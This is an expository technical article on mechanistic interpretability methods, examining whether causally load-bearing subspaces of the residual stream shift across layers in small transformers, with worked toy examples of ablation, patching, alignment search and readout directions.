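# Whether causally load-bearing subspaces shift across layers in small transformers

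## What it would mean for a load-bearing subspace to shift

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols) and usually predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. A given task may depend on only a few directions in the space of these vectors. Those directions may be the same in every layer, or the task may depend on one set in the early layers and another near the output. This matters to anyone who wants to monitor or edit a model at a single layer, because a direction that controls the output at layer 3 may have no effect on it at layer 9.

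### The residual stream and the blocks that write to it

The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the later steps in the way most interpretability research now follows. It calls the vector at a token position the residual stream. Each layer, or block, computes a vector from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks.

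A block has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions: each of its heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from their streams, and adds that average to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. With h for the stream at one position, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the block in essence as two additions:

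h′ = h + Attention(h and the streams at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's prediction.

A direction is a unit vector e in the space of possible streams, and the dot product h·e is the amount of h along it. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Subspaces arise here because the matrices inside an attention head are narrow. Elhage and colleagues say a head typically has 64 or 128 dimensions, while the whole stream has hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap.

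"Small" here means models with one to about twelve layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96. Most are trained on synthetic tasks, such as matching brackets or doing arithmetic, for which the experimenter knows the correct intermediate steps. The models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers and no MLPs. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained larger models on web text, with 12 layers, a 768-dimensional residual stream and 125 million parameters.

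### Why directions at different layers can be compared

All layers of one model share a coordinate system because every block adds to the same vector. Whatever block 1 adds along a direction is still there after block 5 unless some block in between cancels it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) relies on this when it treats a direction found at one layer as a direction of the whole stream. The coordinates are arbitrary, since rotating every matrix that touches the stream would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But that rotation turns all layers together, so the angle between a subspace at layer 2 and a subspace at layer 8 stays the same. Two separately trained models have no common frame. Oskin aligned two models trained from different random seeds by the directions their unembeddings read, and found that the frames in which they held their concepts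 were still about 90° apart, as unrelated frames would be.

A direction can have different roles at different layers, even though the layers share coordinates, because training sets each block's weights separately, and these weights determine which directions the block responds to and which it adds to. The stream also starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one, which is a reason to expect roles to change with depth. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) decodes intermediate streams into vocabulary tokens. In one pretrained model, it finds the input token in layers 0 to 6, the next token in layers 21 to 26, and no meaningful correspondence to either in the layers between.

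Similarity between whole vectors doesn't settle much either. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) confirms that streams at adjacent layers are fairly similar, yet many of the features it learns from the activations are active at only one layer on individual prompts. A comparison can also hide a connection if it measures the two sides in different coordinates. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested whether certain mid-network components in a 12-layer model pass signals to one another. The correlation was −0.02 with the sender scored in vocabulary coordinates and the receiver in those of its own layer, but +0.28 with both in the receiver's coordinates. An apparent shift between layers could come from the same kind of mismatch.

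### Load-bearing, shift and handoff

A subspace is load-bearing at a given layer if ablating it there (removing it from the activations during a run) harms the task more than ablating a random subspace of the same dimension. The random comparison is needed because any large deletion does damage, whichever directions it removes. When Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted 100 random directions from the 128-dimensional stream of a small bracket-tracking transformer, the model lost 59% of its above-chance accuracy.

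A shift occurs when the load-bearing subspace at one layer differs from the one at a later layer. The comparison has to use the smallest subspaces that impair the model when disrupted, since a larger subspace may count as load-bearing only because it contains a smaller one that matters. A shift is a handoff if the model computes the content of the later subspace from the content of the earlier one. A shift can also occur without a handoff. At a fixed token position, attention may bring in content from elsewhere in the prompt, so that the content of the later subspace doesn't depend on the content of the earlier one.

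None of these definitions mentions whether a variable can be read from the stream. Researchers test for that with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the activations. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that it affects what the model does, as a load-bearing subspace must. Darade and Thorat (2026) give a clear example of this difference in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained 10-layer transformers to take three numbers, N, B and D, and report the digit at position D of N written in base B. The obvious way to compute the answer uses the quotient N/B^D, and a linear probe could read this quotient accurately (R² of 0.96) from the stream at the token that holds D. They then replaced what the answer positions receive from that token through attention with the corresponding values from another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in N, or only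 in B, the answers stayed the same, although the quotient was different. If it differed only in D, 99.84% of answers switched to the other prompt's answer. This shows that the model uses only D along this route, even though the probe can read the quotient.

### One bit, three directions

Take a network with two blocks and three perpendicular directions e1, e2 and e3. The input is a bit x, equal to +1 or −1, and the task is to report it. The embedding writes x·e1. Block 1 reads e1 and adds x·e2. Block 2 reads e2 and adds x·e3. The unembedding reads only e3. Removing one direction at one point, and letting the rest of the network run, gives the following:

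| Point of ablation | Stream | Remove e1 | Remove e2 | Remove e3 | x readable from e1 before removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | x·e1 | answer destroyed | no effect | no effect | yes |
| After block 1 | x·e1 + x·e2 | no effect | answer destroyed | no effect | yes |
| After block 2 | x·e1 + x·e2 + x·e3 | no effect | no effect | answer destroyed | yes |

The load-bearing direction shifts from e1 to e2 to e3. Each step is a handoff, because each new direction gets its content from the one before. Yet a probe fitted to e1 right after the embedding keeps working perfectly through the last layer. A researcher who relied on that probe would conclude that the load-bearing direction had not changed, even though deleting e1 after block 1 does not hurt the model's performance.

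*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) builds networks in nearly this way. It compiles short programs into transformer weights and gives each program variable its own orthogonal subspace, reserved for that variable throughout the network. One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, and 12 of those dimensions hold the input. An MLP writes a marker for whether the current token is "x" into one of the other two. The next attention layer averages the markers into the last dimension, which holds the output, and the markers are not needed after that.

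Trained networks are less orderly than the table. Old content need not stay in place. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a 4-layer language model in which six attention heads in layer 2 together cancel about 90% of what one head in layer 0 has written. The last column of the table would not hold in such a model. The table's zeros are also too exact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 small, every subspace of the stream after layer 8 is visible to at least one later component, so a direction that no later component reads is at best an approximation.

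Normalisation adds a further complication. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each block reads it, so the scaling factor depends on everything in the stream. After block 1 the stream in the example has length √2, so with rescaling to length 1, block 2 would receive x/√2 along e2. If e1 were removed, block 2 would receive x, about 41% more, even though e2 had not been changed. This does no harm to a single bit. In general, though, subspaces avoid interfering through this shared factor only if they are mutually orthogonal and the content of each has constant length, as Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) proved for attention in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*.

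### Five arrangements and what each predicts

Suppose the unembedding read e1 and the two blocks added nothing relevant. The same subspace would then be load-bearing throughout the network, and removing e1 at any of the three points would destroy the answer. Patching replaces part of the activations with values from a run on another input. Patching in the e1 component from a run with the opposite bit, at any of the three points, would flip the answer. The subspace would not shift even if the blocks did useful work, such as strengthening the signal along e1.

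In the original example, the network passes the same variable to new directions. An intervention works only on the direction that the next component that reads the variable depends on. To confirm that the variable is passed on, one can flip x along e1 after the embedding and check that it also flips along e2 and e3. The shift can also be gradual. In Oskin's 12-layer models, a single rotation per layer accounts for most of the movement of the concepts under study from one layer to the next (R² of 0.93), even though it was fitted to token representations and never to those concepts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models and found that the concept's directions before and after it took shape were nearly perpendicular in 15.4% of cases, though its measure of rotation depends partly on how finely the method divides the layers. Both results describe where a concept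 lies, but they don't by themselves show that later layers depend on it there.

A network may instead replace an intermediate variable with a result computed from it. For example, if a second input bit w lies along a fourth direction e4 and block 2 writes the product x·w to e3, the load-bearing directions are e1 and e4 at the input, e2 and e4 after block 1, and e3 after block 2. Ablating only e1, e2 and e3, one at a time, gives exactly the same table as the relay. Patching can distinguish the two if the source run is chosen well, for example one with both bits flipped so that the product is unchanged. Inserting that run's e2 component after block 1 flips the answer, because the original w is still in place. Inserting its e3 component after block 2 changes nothing. In a relay, the two patches would always have the same effect, because e2 and e3 carry the same bit. The Tracr program above works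 this way, computing markers first and then their average. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes something similar in a far larger model, where early components carry the stack of open brackets and later ones write the closing bracket.

Redundant copies are the arrangement most likely to mislead. Suppose that after block 1, e1 and e2 hold copies of the same value, and block 2 reads their sum and writes only its sign to e3. Removing either e1 or e2 alone after block 1 has no effect, but removing both destroys the answer, so the plane they span is load-bearing. A table of single-direction ablations would miss this plane, showing e1 as load-bearing before block 1, no direction after block 1, and e3 after block 2. Patching behaves differently from ablation because flipping one copy makes the two cancel, which leaves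 the model with no answer. Jiang gives the example of a variable y stored twice, as (y, y), where a new probe can still read one coordinate after the other is deleted. In the bracket-tracking transformer, a probe retrained after such a deletion recovered its full accuracy. An ablation may also have no effect because later layers compensate for what was removed. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that later layers can partly repair perturbations of narrow subspaces close to the prediction.

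Finally, the information may move to another token position without changing direction. Suppose attention in block 1 copies x from the first token to the last and writes it along e1 there too. Before block 1, removing e1 at the first token destroys the answer. After block 1, that removal has no effect, and e1 must be removed at the last token instead. An experimenter who tested only one of these positions would see the load-bearing subspace disappear or appear, even though its direction had not changed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, observed such a move in 2-layer models that have to match each closing bracket to its opener. They ran the model on a corrupted input and inserted correct activations at the closing bracket. This restored essentially none of the correct answers when done before the second layer's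 attention, and all of them when done after it. On harder versions of the task, blocking the one attention link from the closing bracket to its opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

*CausalGym* (2024) points out that information from the input can reach the output only through the residual stream, so a feature that influences the answer should have a causally effective subspace at one or more token positions in every layer. If the effect disappears at one position, the next step is to test the others.

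## Measuring a subspace's causal role layer by layer

To test whether a load-bearing subspace shifts, researchers choose a candidate subspace at each layer, intervene on it while the model runs, and compare the effects across layers. In the formulas below, h is the d-dimensional residual stream vector at one token position, and Q is a d × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the k-dimensional subspace. The product QQᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace, whichever such columns are chosen.

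### Choosing the subspace

Principal components are the easiest choice to compute. They are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and using them assumes that what varies most also matters most. This assumption can easily fail, because a task may depend on one bit with little variance while the leading components hold token identity or position. Taking the components of differences between paired runs helps, because whatever the two prompts share cancels out. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, does this in small transformers, collecting 64 difference vectors for each attention head and MLP from 32 pairs of prompts. Khemais then keeps the fewest directions that hold 90% of the vectors' total squared length, up to four for an attention head and eight for an MLP.

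A researcher who uses probe directions must name a variable in advance and assume that the model uses it where the probe reads it. The base-conversion example in the previous section shows that this assumption is unsafe. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes probe directions one after another until no linear probe can read the variable. It removes more copies of the variable than a single probe direction would, including any that the model never uses.

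*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which selects a subspace by its effect on the output. The researcher first writes a causal model, a short program with named intermediate variables. The researcher then sets one variable to the value it takes on a different input, and the program computes the resulting answer. With the network's weights frozen, gradient descent trains a rotation of the activations so that patching a fixed set of k rotated coordinates makes the network give the same answer. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network's answer matches the program's.

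Their introductory example shows why the rotation is needed. A linear network computes whether two bits p and q are both 1. It rotates the vector (p, q) by 20° to get two hidden units, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. On the input (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94. If the first unit represented p, copying its value from the input (1, 1) would change the output to "true". That value is 0.60, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still "false". Rotating the hidden units back by 20° makes the first coordinate exactly p. Copying that coordinate from (1, 1) gives 0.08, so the output becomes "true".

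DAS assumes that the program is right and that the variable occupies a linear subspace of the chosen dimension. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) relaxes the second assumption with Boundless DAS, a variant that learns both the rotation and how many rotated coordinates to include. This is a drawback when comparing layers, because the learned subspace may be larger than the smallest one that works.

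An unsupervised partition splits the whole stream into perpendicular subspaces without labels or a program. It uses a statistical criterion, such as making the parts as independent as possible, and the researcher then works out what each part carries. This method assumes that the model keeps different variables in separate, perpendicular subspaces. The boundaries may also move between layers for reasons unrelated to the task.

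### Removing the subspace, or everything else

Ablation replaces the part of the stream inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − QQᵀ(h − μ)

Zero ablation sets μ to zero. Mean ablation sets μ to the average stream at that layer and position over many inputs. Resampling ablation sets it to the stream from another input drawn at random.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give different results. Suppose a direction holds the value 6 on every input and a later block needs that value. Zero ablation does damage, although the direction carries no information about the input, while mean ablation and resampling change nothing. Such constant offsets can grow or shrink with depth, so zero-ablation damage may rise across the layers for that reason alone. Mean ablation can insert a value the model never produces. If the direction holds 5 when the answer is A and 7 when it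 is B, the mean is 6, and the outcome depends on how a later block treats it. Resampling inserts 5 or 7. If the two answers are equally common, accuracy falls to 50% and no lower, because half of the random draws come from inputs with the same answer.

All three versions need the matched random control from the definition of a load-bearing subspace, run at the same layer and positions and averaged over several draws. This control can be too weak. A random k-dimensional subspace holds on average k/d of the squared length of h − μ, while the top k principal components hold much more, so ablating them may do more damage simply because it removes more. A stricter control draws its random directions from the high-variance part of the stream and also matches the amount removed.

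Removing a subspace from the stream also differs from removing a component such as an attention head. Stream ablation deletes everything that earlier blocks have written to the subspace, while component ablation deletes only what one component wrote and leaves what other blocks wrote along the same directions. For a single component, editing the weights has the same effect as projecting the output during the run. Khemais proves this and confirms it in five trained networks, where the two methods differed by at most 0.000008 logits.

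The opposite intervention keeps only the subspace:

h′ = μ + QQᵀ(h − μ)

This tests whether the subspace is sufficient. In the one-bit network of the previous section, keeping only e2 after block 1 preserves the answer. With the redundant copies described there, keeping or removing either copy preserves the answer. If the answer is the product of two bits on separate directions, keeping only one bit or removing one destroys the answer. Running both tests separates redundant copies from jointly necessary variables, which ablation alone can't do. When k is small, losing the answer is hard to interpret because the intervention also discards position information and changes the scaling factor that each block applies. Preserving the answer is more informative, provided that random subspaces of the same size don't preserve it.

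### Patching the subspace

Patching takes the replacement from a chosen source run:

h′ = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Patching uses the ablation formula with h_source in place of μ, so resampling ablation amounts to patching from a random input. In patching, the researcher picks the source so that the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer. Ablation shows that disrupting the subspace harms the model's performance, and patching can also show which variable the subspace carries.

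In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give a layer-by-layer example in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. Given "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", the model should predict "Anna", the name that occurs only once. At each location tested at the last token, they fitted one DAS direction for the repeated name's position, meaning whether it was the first or second of the two names introduced. Counting layers from 0, IIA was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output, and 69% in the stream leaving it. The attention outputs of later layers carried no information about this position, and the correct name itself could be patched from layer 9 on. The network seems to replace an intermediate variable, the position, with the result, the name. But because a new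 direction was fitted each time, IIA at each layer shows only where a variable can be patched, not whether its direction changed. Testing for that change requires applying a direction fitted at one layer to another layer.

### Comparing one layer with another

A transfer matrix tests the subspace fitted at each layer on every layer. The researcher fits Q at layer l and patches the same subspace at layer m, taking both h_base and h_source from layer m. The entry in row l and column m is the effect of this patch minus the effect of patching a random subspace at layer m. If the load-bearing subspace stays the same across layers, all the entries are high. In the one-bit network, only the diagonal entries differ from zero, because each of the three directions works at only one point.

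Gradual rotation produces a band around the diagonal, and the band's apparent width depends on the score. Suppose the stream holds a bit x along a direction that turns by 30° per layer in a fixed plane, and each layer's readers respond only to the current direction. A direction fitted at one layer and used at a later one makes an angle θ with the later layer's current direction. Patching along the fitted direction from an input with the opposite bit changes the signal from x to x(1 − 2cos²θ), while ablating it to zero leaves x(1 − cos²θ).

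| Layers between fit and use | Angle | Signal after patching | Signal after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | −x | 0 |
| 1 | 30° | −0.5x | 0.25x |
| 2 | 60° | 0.5x | 0.75x |
| 3 | 90° | x | x |

If the answer depends only on the signal's sign, the patch flips every answer one layer away and none two layers away. This would look like an abrupt change, although the direction turns at a constant rate. Ablation would reduce accuracy only at the layer where the direction was fitted, because even one layer away a quarter of the signal remains, with the right sign. Logit differences would show the gradual change in both columns.

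The matrix can also be asymmetric simply because the bases differ in size. For example, if the layer 2 basis contains only e1 and the layer 8 basis spans e1 and e2, the layer 8 basis may work at both layers while the layer 2 basis works only at layer 2. Fitting the smallest effective subspace at each layer avoids this.

Principal angles compare two subspaces without running the model. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the pair already matched, and so on for k angles. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂. The mean of the squared cosines is an overlap score, equal to 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

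The overlap score should be compared with its expected value for random subspaces. A random unit vector has on average k/d of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace, so two random k-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of k/d. With k = 8 and d = 768, this is about 0.01. With k = 100 and d = 128, it is 0.78, and the two subspaces must share at least 72 dimensions. A high overlap at these sizes would not be evidence that the load-bearing subspace had stayed in place. The baseline is higher still when activations concentrate in a small part of the stream, since any two subspaces fitted to them will tend to lie in that part.

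Two good estimates of the same subspace don't coincide exactly, even at one layer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* compares two directions for the name-position bit in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8. One comes from DAS and the other from the gradient of the attention scores of later heads that use the bit. Patching along either direction shifts the model strongly toward the wrong name, but the cosine between them is about 0.78, an angle of 39°. The typical value for random directions is about 0.03. An angle of 39° between directions fitted at different layers would therefore be weak evidence of a shift. Repeating the fit at one layer with different data or random seeds shows how much difference to expect from the method alone.

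Staged ablation tests for a handoff between subspaces. Angles and the transfer matrix can't establish one, since both would look the same if the later subspace got its content from elsewhere. The experimenter ablates the early subspace at layer l, lets the network run to layer m, and checks whether the later subspace still receives its usual content. In the one-bit network, removing e1 after the embedding leaves e2 empty after block 1. The check should use the later basis from the intact model, because a refitted probe might find the variable in some other subspace. A random ablation at layer l shows how much of the loss is general damage.

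If the later subspace fills up anyway, its content may have come from another token position, from a redundant copy, or from repair. If it does not, restoration provides the next test. With the early ablation still in force, the experimenter puts the later subspace's original value back at layer m. The recovered share is

(restored performance − ablated performance) / (intact performance − ablated performance)

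A share near 1 means that restoring the later subspace is enough to undo the damage, as expected if there is a handoff. A low share suggests that the early subspace also affects the output by other routes, or that removing it disturbed something else. The control is to restore a random subspace of the same dimension. A high share is weaker evidence of a handoff the closer m is to the output, because restoring the directions that the unembedding reads restores the answer directly, however the model computed it.

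### Repair

Ablation results also depend on how the rest of the network responds. Khemais cites the "Hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues (2023) documented in a language model. After they ablated an attention layer, later layers compensated. Later layers may recompute the missing content from another copy, or components that are normally inactive on the task may take over. The measured loss then reflects only the damage that remains after this compensation, so it can greatly understate how much the model normally depends on the subspace.

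Comparing layers by ablation can understate the importance of early subspaces, because an early ablation leaves more blocks that can repair the damage. Suppose a 12-block model depends equally on a subspace at every depth, and each later block repairs 20% of the remaining damage. An ablation after block 2 leaves ten blocks, so 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the damage reaches the output. If the ablation comes after block 10, only two blocks remain and 64% of the damage reaches the output. The late subspace would then seem about six times as important as the early one.

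One way to prevent later components from compensating for an ablation is to hold their outputs at their values from the intact run. This also prevents them from processing the ablated signal as they normally would, so it measures only the direct path to the output. Another way is to ablate the subspace again at every later layer, which prevents refilling but also deletes any unrelated content that later blocks write there. Staged ablation is more informative because it shows whether the content returns and at which layer.

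### When patching and ablation disagree at one site

Ablation can understate a component's importance even when no repair occurs. Khemais shows this in small transformers trained on a lookup task. In the main experiments, each prompt lists three key-value pairs over eight symbols, followed by a marker and a displayed token. One marker means that the displayed token is the key to look up, while the other means that the network must first convert the token into the key using a fixed permutation. Paired prompts have the same answer but different markers, so patching a component from one prompt into the other tests whether it carries the choice between the two procedures.

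In one network, a search over components found that a single site, the output of the first layer's MLP, was sufficient under patching. Across 20 validation pairs, patching it moved the relevant logit difference by a median of 1.043 times the full distance to the source run and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights that feed this site still left 57% of answers correct on the format that had received the patch. Nearly all the other answers matched what the network would output if it treated the displayed token literally, bringing the total for both kinds to 99.3%. The ablation therefore disrupted the choice of procedure but left the lookup itself intact. A researcher who ran only the ablation could reasonably call the site dispensable for most inputs, although the patching result alone would make it look decisive.

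Patching and zero ablation can disagree because they measure different quantities. Patching moves the output by the difference between a component's values in the source and base runs, while zero ablation moves it by the size of the component's value in the base run. Suppose the sign of the sum of two components determines the answer. Each component contributes 1 on the source input, for a total of 2, and −½ on the base input, for a total of −1. Patching one component changes the base total to 1 − ½ = ½, which flips the answer. Zero-ablating one leaves −½, so the answer stays the same. The two results differ even though neither component compensates for a change in the other. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other.

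The 57% figure comes from one site in one network, so it shows that such a disagreement occurs but is little evidence of how common it is. In another of the networks, removing one direction from an attention head made the network wrongly apply the translation on 93% of prompts in the format that does not require it. Removing directions from the same layer's MLP as well reversed the error. The network failed to translate on 97.7% of prompts in the format that requires translation, and handled the other format almost perfectly. Damage does not simply add up as the ablated set grows, which is another reason to compare layers by their smallest effective subspaces.

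### Patches that work through a dormant direction

A patch can also overstate a subspace's role. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes patches that produce the predicted answer even though the direction they patch plays no part in the normal computation. Their example is a linear network with three hidden units. The units hold (x, 0, x) on input x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected because the output does not depend on it, and the second is dormant because it is always 0, although the output depends on it.

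Patching along the diagonal between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from input 5 into input 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching the third unit. The disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch carries part of that difference into the dormant second unit, which affects the output. The other tests do not expose the problem. Removing the diagonal on input 1 leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and changes the output from 1 to 0, while keeping only the diagonal leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the correct output of 1.

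In GPT-2 small, the three researchers ran DAS on the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP to look for the name-position bit. They scored each patch by how much of the logit difference between the two names it removed. A score above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The fitted direction removed 46.7%. The MLP's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero, and without its component in that nullspace the direction removed only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference in favor of the right name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. In the residual stream after layer 8, by contrast, one direction removed 140.7%, and it still removed 127.5% without the part that the three main heads using this bit can't read.

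Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. They apply the nullspace decomposition to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of that direction outside the nullspace is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shortened vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the test. The same calculation for the diagonal gives 2.6, which makes the supposedly illusory direction look better than the real one. If the shortened vectors are rescaled to unit length, as in the original experiments, both give exactly 5, because they point in the only direction that affects the output. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, but the calculated outputs contradict this. Either way, the toy network is too simple for the test to separate the two directions.

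They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. A score based on logits can move halfway to its target while every answer stays the same. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had defended their score by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three patches of this size would change the prediction. Both arguments have force, but they concern the hidden units of an MLP. The two groups largely agree about the residual stream, where one direction after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers in one study and 75% in the other.

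The residual stream is safer because all the information at a token position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. But patching it can still mislead when the causal role shifts between layers. After block 1 of the one-bit network, e1 still holds x, although nothing reads it any longer. If the network also has a direction e5 that is always zero but that block 2 would read with weight 2, patching along the diagonal between e1 and e5 flips the answer. e1 then seems to be load-bearing after its role has ended. DAS could select this diagonal and hide the shift. Patching e1 and e5 separately would reveal the error, since neither patch has any effect alone.

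### Activations that the model never produces

Changing a dormant direction puts the model in a state that it doesn't reach on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, treat this as one case of a wider problem. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) produces (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and so outside the disc. They prove that enough patches of this kind will produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the patched coordinates. They also tested three methods on language models (shifts along a mean difference, reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, and Boundless DAS), and all three produced activations that differed measurably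 from natural ones.

Such divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, for example because they use only the sign of a coordinate and the patch leaves that sign unchanged. It is harmful when it activates an otherwise inactive pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit and never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one input of class B changes the answer to A, but only by activating the third unit. The answer confirms the hypothesis even though the network never produces it this way on natural inputs.

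Their remedy adds a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. On a synthetic task, training on this term alone reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. It makes sense to report this distance for every entry of a transfer matrix, because a basis fitted at layer 2 may combine coordinates at layer 8 that never occur together, and the patch's effect there could come from that combination.

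### How much freedom the search may have

DAS looks for linear subspaces, so it can miss a variable that a network stores along a curve. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible map can replace the rotation, nearly any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task perfectly, so a fit is little evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The proof requires that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that every layer preserves all information about the input, that every output remains reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough units in the right order to host the algorithm's variables.

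Their experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. With a flexible map, they reached 100% IIA on the repeated-name task in randomly initialized language models. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only when the model had been fully trained. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The results on random networks show that such a map can be learned in practice, at least on this task.

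They trained a three-layer attention-free network to judge whether two pairs of inputs match, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. With linear maps, IIA for the variables representing whether each pair is equal fell sharply in the third layer. With flexible maps, it stayed nearly perfect in all three. A researcher using linear DAS might conclude that the network had stopped representing these variables, or had moved them, when it may only have stopped representing them linearly. The result with flexible maps can't settle which of these happened, because the same kind of map also reached over 80% IIA in untrained networks.

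Claims about a shift apply only to linear subspaces of a stated dimension k. The architecture gives some reason for this restriction, since each block first multiplies the rescaled residual stream by matrices, but an MLP can then decode a curved representation. A useful control is to run the same subspace search on an untrained copy of the model, with the same k and amount of data. If the search also succeeds there, its success in the trained model does not show that training put the variable in that subspace.

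## What is special about the last layers

Only certain directions of the final residual stream can influence the choice of answer, so some change in the load-bearing subspace near the output is unavoidable in almost any transformer. If interventions find one load-bearing subspace through most of a network and a different one near the output, the network may have moved its computation from one set of directions to another, but the difference may also be due to this unavoidable change.

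### Readout directions

Before the network computes its logits, it normalizes the stream one last time. In RMSNorm, the simpler of the two usual methods, it divides the stream by a scale s, the root mean square of the stream's coordinates, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. It then takes the dot product of the result with each token's row of the unembedding. Let h be the stream leaving the last block, and let wᵢ be token i's row with every coordinate multiplied by its gain. The logit of token i is

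ℓᵢ = wᵢ·h / s

GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean changes wᵢ in a fixed way, and the bias adds a constant cᵢ to each logit. The difference between two logits is then

ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h / s + (cᵢ − cⱼ)

If a task has two possible answers, the choice depends on h only through its component along w₁ − w₂ and through s. With K answers, the difference between any two readout vectors is a combination of the K − 1 differences w₂ − w₁, w₃ − w₁, …, w_K − w₁. For example, w₃ − w₂ = (w₃ − w₁) − (w₂ − w₁). So apart from the scale, a choice among K answers depends on at most K − 1 readout directions.

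Take a four-dimensional stream h = (2, 4, 4, 8) and two answers with w₁ = (3, 1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (−2, 1, 0, 0). The network uses RMSNorm, so s is 5. The difference w₁ − w₂ is (5, 0, 0, 0), which makes the first coordinate direction, e1, the only readout direction. Removing one coordinate at a time gives the following:

| Direction removed | Scale s | Logit of answer 1 | Logit of answer 2 | Difference |
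|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| e1 | 4.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| e2 | 4.58 | 1.31 | −0.87 | 2.18 |
| e3 | 4.58 | 2.18 | 0.00 | 2.18 |
| e4 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

Only removing e1 destroys the choice between the answers. The largest component of the stream lies along e4, and removing it raises the probability of answer 1 relative to answer 2 from 88% to 97%. With LayerNorm's constants, a change of scale can even reverse the answer. If c₁ − c₂ were −2.5, the intact difference would be −0.5 and answer 2 would be more likely. Removing e4, although it is perpendicular to the readout direction, would raise the difference to 0.83 and make answer 1 more likely.

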